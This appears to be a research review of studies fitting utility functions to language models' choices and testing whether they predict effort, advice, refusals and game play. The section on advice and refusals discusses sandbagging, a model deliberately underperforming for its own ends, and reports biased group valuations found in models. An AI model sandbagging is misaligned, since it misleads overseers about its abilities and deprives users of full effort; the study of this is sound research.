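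These results are mainly evidence about whether a utility function fits choices already made, and weaker evidence about what the model wants. A reasoning model may treat a problem that states the odds and the prizes as an exercise in calculating expected values. When Tak and colleagues used one sentence in the prompt to tell the model to feel fear, it stopped gambling altogether, even when the gamble paid far more on average, and a different utility function fitted its choices.

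Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. Each option was a letter that stood for an asset with a given expected return and standard deviation, and the gap between token scores measured the strength of a model's preference. For models whose scores are private, Buchanan and Foster estimated the gap from repeated answers. In one choice, the first asset has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Suppose an asset's utility is its expected return minus k times the square of its standard deviation. The first asset is then worth 0.05 − 0.01k and the second 0.12 − 0.04k, so a model should choose the first, safer asset when k is above about 2.3.

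The models almost never chose an asset that was worse in both return and risk, they ranked assets transitively, and the assets' scores changed smoothly with return and risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. But moving an asset to another place in the menu could change its score, and so could adding a third asset that was strictly worse than one already there. For example, if the gap between two assets' scores is 2, the model picks the better one 88% of the time. If adding a useless third asset reduces the gap to 1, the model still favors the better one, but picks it in only 73% of the cases where it picks either of the original two. If the gap had been 0.2, a similar shift would have reversed the preference.

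If the gaps between assets change when an irrelevant asset is added, a utility function fitted to one menu may rank the assets correctly in another but give the wrong odds. Buchanan and Foster's results are therefore better evidence for a stable ranking of assets than for a stable utility function.

Their measure of Completeness is only the probability that a model replies with one of the permitted letters. A model with a preferential gap would get a perfect score if it always replied A or B, so neither this measure nor Mazeika and colleagues' decisiveness tests whether a model satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's Completeness axiom.

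Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model they tested, whereas Tak and colleagues found almost none in Qwen-3-4B. The two studies used different models and different problems, and one required an immediate answer while the other allowed reasoning. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but the conflict is still a reason not to assume that a model will show the same attitude to risk in a different kind of test.

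Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a model towards utility functions with chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Here the training objective did predict the fitted utility, at least for choices between assets.

### Model, persona or conversation

Isaiah Andrews proposes turning such tests into a general method for evaluating and training AI systems. An evaluator generates choice problems, records a model's answers and computes a penalty that is zero exactly when some objective explains all of them. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answers or what the model ought to want. Afriat's theorem provides one such test for purchases, and a theorem of Bruno de Finetti provides another for beliefs. De Finetti showed that stated probabilities fit the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

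Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. A bettor can sell the model a bet on each outcome that pays a stake of 0.50 if it wins, charging 0.30 for rain and 0.25 for no rain. She collects 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains, so she makes a certain profit of 0.05 per unit of total stake. That profit is the penalty, and training could reduce it. Andrews stresses that terrible beliefs and values can be perfectly coherent, so a penalty of zero doesn't make a model accurate or its aims good.

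Andrews would assign the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and check its consistency only within that role. He doubts that answers given in different roles should agree. Suppose a model picks bonds over shares when playing a pensioner's adviser, and shares over bonds when playing a hedge fund manager. Its answers are consistent within each role, but an evaluator who pools them will find that the model prefers each investment to the other.

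This rule determines which system a test treats as having the preferences. The candidates include the model (the trained parameters, whatever the prompt), a persona (the character the model plays under certain instructions), and a single conversation (in which everything said so far affects the next choice). The trader who had to open a new conversation for each swap of holidays was exploiting the model but not any one conversation.

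A utility function is easier to fit when the agent is defined more narrowly, but it predicts less. If the agent is the adviser persona, the evaluator can ignore the choices the model makes as a hedge fund manager, but the adviser's utility function then doesn't predict how the model will invest when a user gives it another role. The same problem arises when the prompt assigns no role, because developers train chat models to have a default character, and the experiment may measure that character's preferences.

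Giving a model a fixed role doesn't guarantee coherent preferences. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models much less likely to pass Afriat's test. A persona may be a worse candidate for having a utility function than the default assistant, at least when the persona is defined only by a short prompt.

We can compare the candidates by fitting utilities in one setting and using them in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. It then extends the test to utilities by collecting choices between 50 outcomes in each context, fitting a separate Thurstonian model to each set of choices, and comparing the rankings and the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country equal one life in another. It sets "no change" at 0 in every context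 to give the utilities a common reference point.

If the functions agree across contexts, it makes sense to attribute one utility function to the model. If they differ but each predicts new choices in its own context, each should be attributed to the model together with that context. The shift in country rankings is already evidence against treating Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates as fixed properties of a model.

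### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

A utility function is more useful for predicting behaviour if it also applies when nobody is asking the model to compare outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure in four domains. The outcomes in three domains were saving different numbers of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and those in the fourth were political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

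Some of that accuracy is easy to get, because any model that prefers saving 1,000 Buddhists to saving one will make many predictable choices. But the policies contained no such numbers, and the utilities still predicted 92.1% of choices between them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about experiments of the same design, describes most of the preferences as sensible, such as valuing elephants above cockroaches. It also reports preferences that presumably nobody intended: the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

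Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model a writing task: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The options in this experiment were different ways of writing, and the outcomes were the projects the sponsor would fund. A model was expected to write better when it preferred the project.

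The researchers ran further comparisons to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome against children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
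| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Two versions that both promised to fund the children's hospital differed only in whether they included a plea for effort. The plea made essays about 17 words longer and technical reports about 66 words longer, and the judges preferred the results. Swapping a dispreferred outcome for a preferred one changed those lengths by less than 2 words.

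The main comparison covered 8,400 pairs of entries, and the judges declared a tie in 54% of them. Excluding the ties makes a small effect easier to see, since only pairs with a visible difference remain. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help, nor did promising to save 1,000 lives instead of promising nothing. A small effect remains possible, but these utilities did not usefully predict effort.

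Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the procedure doesn't find "desires" that motivate the models as comparable preferences would motivate an animal. Their results don't challenge the claim about past choices, because the utility function still fits the paired answers. The results are strong evidence against extending the claim about future choices from those answers to writing tasks. They are weaker evidence about the models' internal workings, since a network could store a value for each outcome and use it only when someone asks for a comparison.

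### Whether the models believed the offer

A defender of the fitted utilities could reply that the models doubted the sponsor would pay. The prompt looks like an experiment, and no model could check whether the offer was real. Suppose a model assigns a 1% chance to the offer being real, extra care would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the preferred outcome is worth 2 units more than nothing. Extra care is then worth only 0.01 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.002 units, so a model could have strong preferences and still make no extra effort.

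This defence must also assume that effort lowers the model's utility or conflicts with something else the model aims at, such as writing an answer of the usual length. Otherwise, even 0.002 units would be a reason to take care. The assumption may be true, but it needs support from evidence about the model, not from the need to save the fitted function.

The comparison with harmful outcomes is also a problem for the defence, because the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, though the sponsor was no more credible than before. The promise therefore affected their writing, but this doesn't show that they believed it. They may have reacted to the harmful words without believing that anyone would act on them, much as a model may refuse to write a harmful scene in a story. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright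 refusals before the judging. The weaker entries that remained could be milder forms of the same trained reaction.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve disbelief, is that saving one cockroach may rank near the bottom and still be better than saving nothing. A model that maximised expected utility and had little reason to save effort would then try equally hard for the cockroach and for 1,000 people, so the comparison would show no difference. This can't be the full explanation, because the plea for effort showed that the models had not been doing their best. It also explains the policy results poorly. Most of the models ranked a total ban on abortion near the bottom, and a model that thought it worse than no change would have a reason to lose. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that larger gaps in utility mattered more in that domain either. They could examine this further by adding "no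 change" to the ranking, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* does, and offering outcomes ranked above and below it.

Alternatively, the models may have preferences about outcomes but work to a standard that doesn't depend on those preferences, just as a conscientious translator doesn't translate worse for a charity she finds dull. On this view, a plea for effort works because it indicates what the user wants, whereas the sponsor's promise only describes what would happen afterwards. The fitted utilities would then reflect real preferences, but these would have little influence on how well the model carries out a request.

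Disbelief is therefore a reasonable objection to the conclusion that the models have no preferences. It is a weaker defence of the fitted utility function as a guide to behaviour, because the paired questions were hypothetical too. If a model's preferences affect its work only when it believes the stakes are real, researchers need to measure them under those conditions. They could make real donations, give the model records of earlier payments that it can check, and ask how likely it thinks the next payment is. Disbelief explains the earlier result if entries for preferred causes improve as that probability rises, but not if they fail to improve even when the model is nearly certain.

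### Advice, refusals and strategic games

Models' preferences predict some of their other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured which entities models prefer and tested whether these preferences affected the models' behaviour when they were not told to act on them. They ran the study because they were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can sandbag for its own ends only if its preferences affect its behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

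The two studies are fairly consistent. Donation advice requires comparing causes, much like the paired questions that revealed the preferences. Refusals are less similar to those questions, since the user hasn't asked for a ranking, and they are evidence that the preferences affect more than answers to paired questions. The quality of unrelated work is the least similar, and there the effect is hard to find. This supports a utility function of limited scope, covering some decisions about the entities themselves but not how hard a model works.

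*Value Leakage* (2026) suggests that the range may sometimes be wider. It reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence is a form of effort, so this seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but it does so only if persistence follows each model's own ranking of recipients. If the models just give up sooner for a few recipients that developers trained them to avoid, the finding resembles the harmful-outcome comparison. Long tasks may also give preferences more chances to affect effort than a single essay does, because the model repeatedly decides whether to continue.

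In most of these studies, a model's beliefs could be mistaken for its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, reduce this risk by asking for the model's probabilities as well as its choice. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of a disease and recommends treatment. If it minimises expected cost, it must regard missing the disease as at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Repeating this for many patients narrows the range of possible cost ratios. The options are the decisions, the outcomes are the possible errors, and the preference is the set of costs that best explains the decisions. The method still assumes that the model's stated probabilities are the ones that affect its choice.

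Beliefs matter even more when the outcome depends on someone else. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which private and shared interests conflict. Players contribute to a common pot that benefits everybody in one game, face a collective risk in another, and share a limited resource in the third. The options were the moves in each game. The outcomes combined the model's payoff, the other player's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment, and the preference was the weight a model gave to each.

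A model may contribute to the pot for different reasons. Suppose there are two players, and every token in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, which they split equally. A player who contributes one token gets 0.75 back, losing 0.25, while the other player gains 0.75. A model should contribute if it values the other player's tokens at more than a third of its own. But a purely selfish model should also contribute if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other player will respond with an extra token in the next round. An analyst who assumed perfect planning and no expectation of repayment would wrongly conclude that the selfish model values the other player's tokens.

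Abels and colleagues therefore fitted the weights together with parameters for limited planning, discounting of later rounds, a tendency to repeat moves and random lapses. This predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal play. They also gave the models 15 established tests from economics and psychology that measure the same social and environmental concerns one at a time. Preferences inferred from these tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but models of behaviour fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others.

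The second result supports the claim about future choices better than accuracy on held-out pairs does, because the games differ in their rules and incentives. But it doesn't isolate utility, since the fitted models also include habits and planning limits, which may account for part of the success. We also can't infer from it what happens inside the network.

The result also leaves open whether the preferences belong to the model or to its assigned persona. Throughout the study, prompts assigned the models personas with 24 different profiles, such as caring more about the environment than about their own payoff. The inferred weights mostly matched these instructions. A model that behaves similarly in two games may therefore be following the same instruction in both. To find out whether the model itself contributes a stable preference, researchers could fit the weights under one persona, then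 change or remove the persona and test how well those weights predict choices in the next game.
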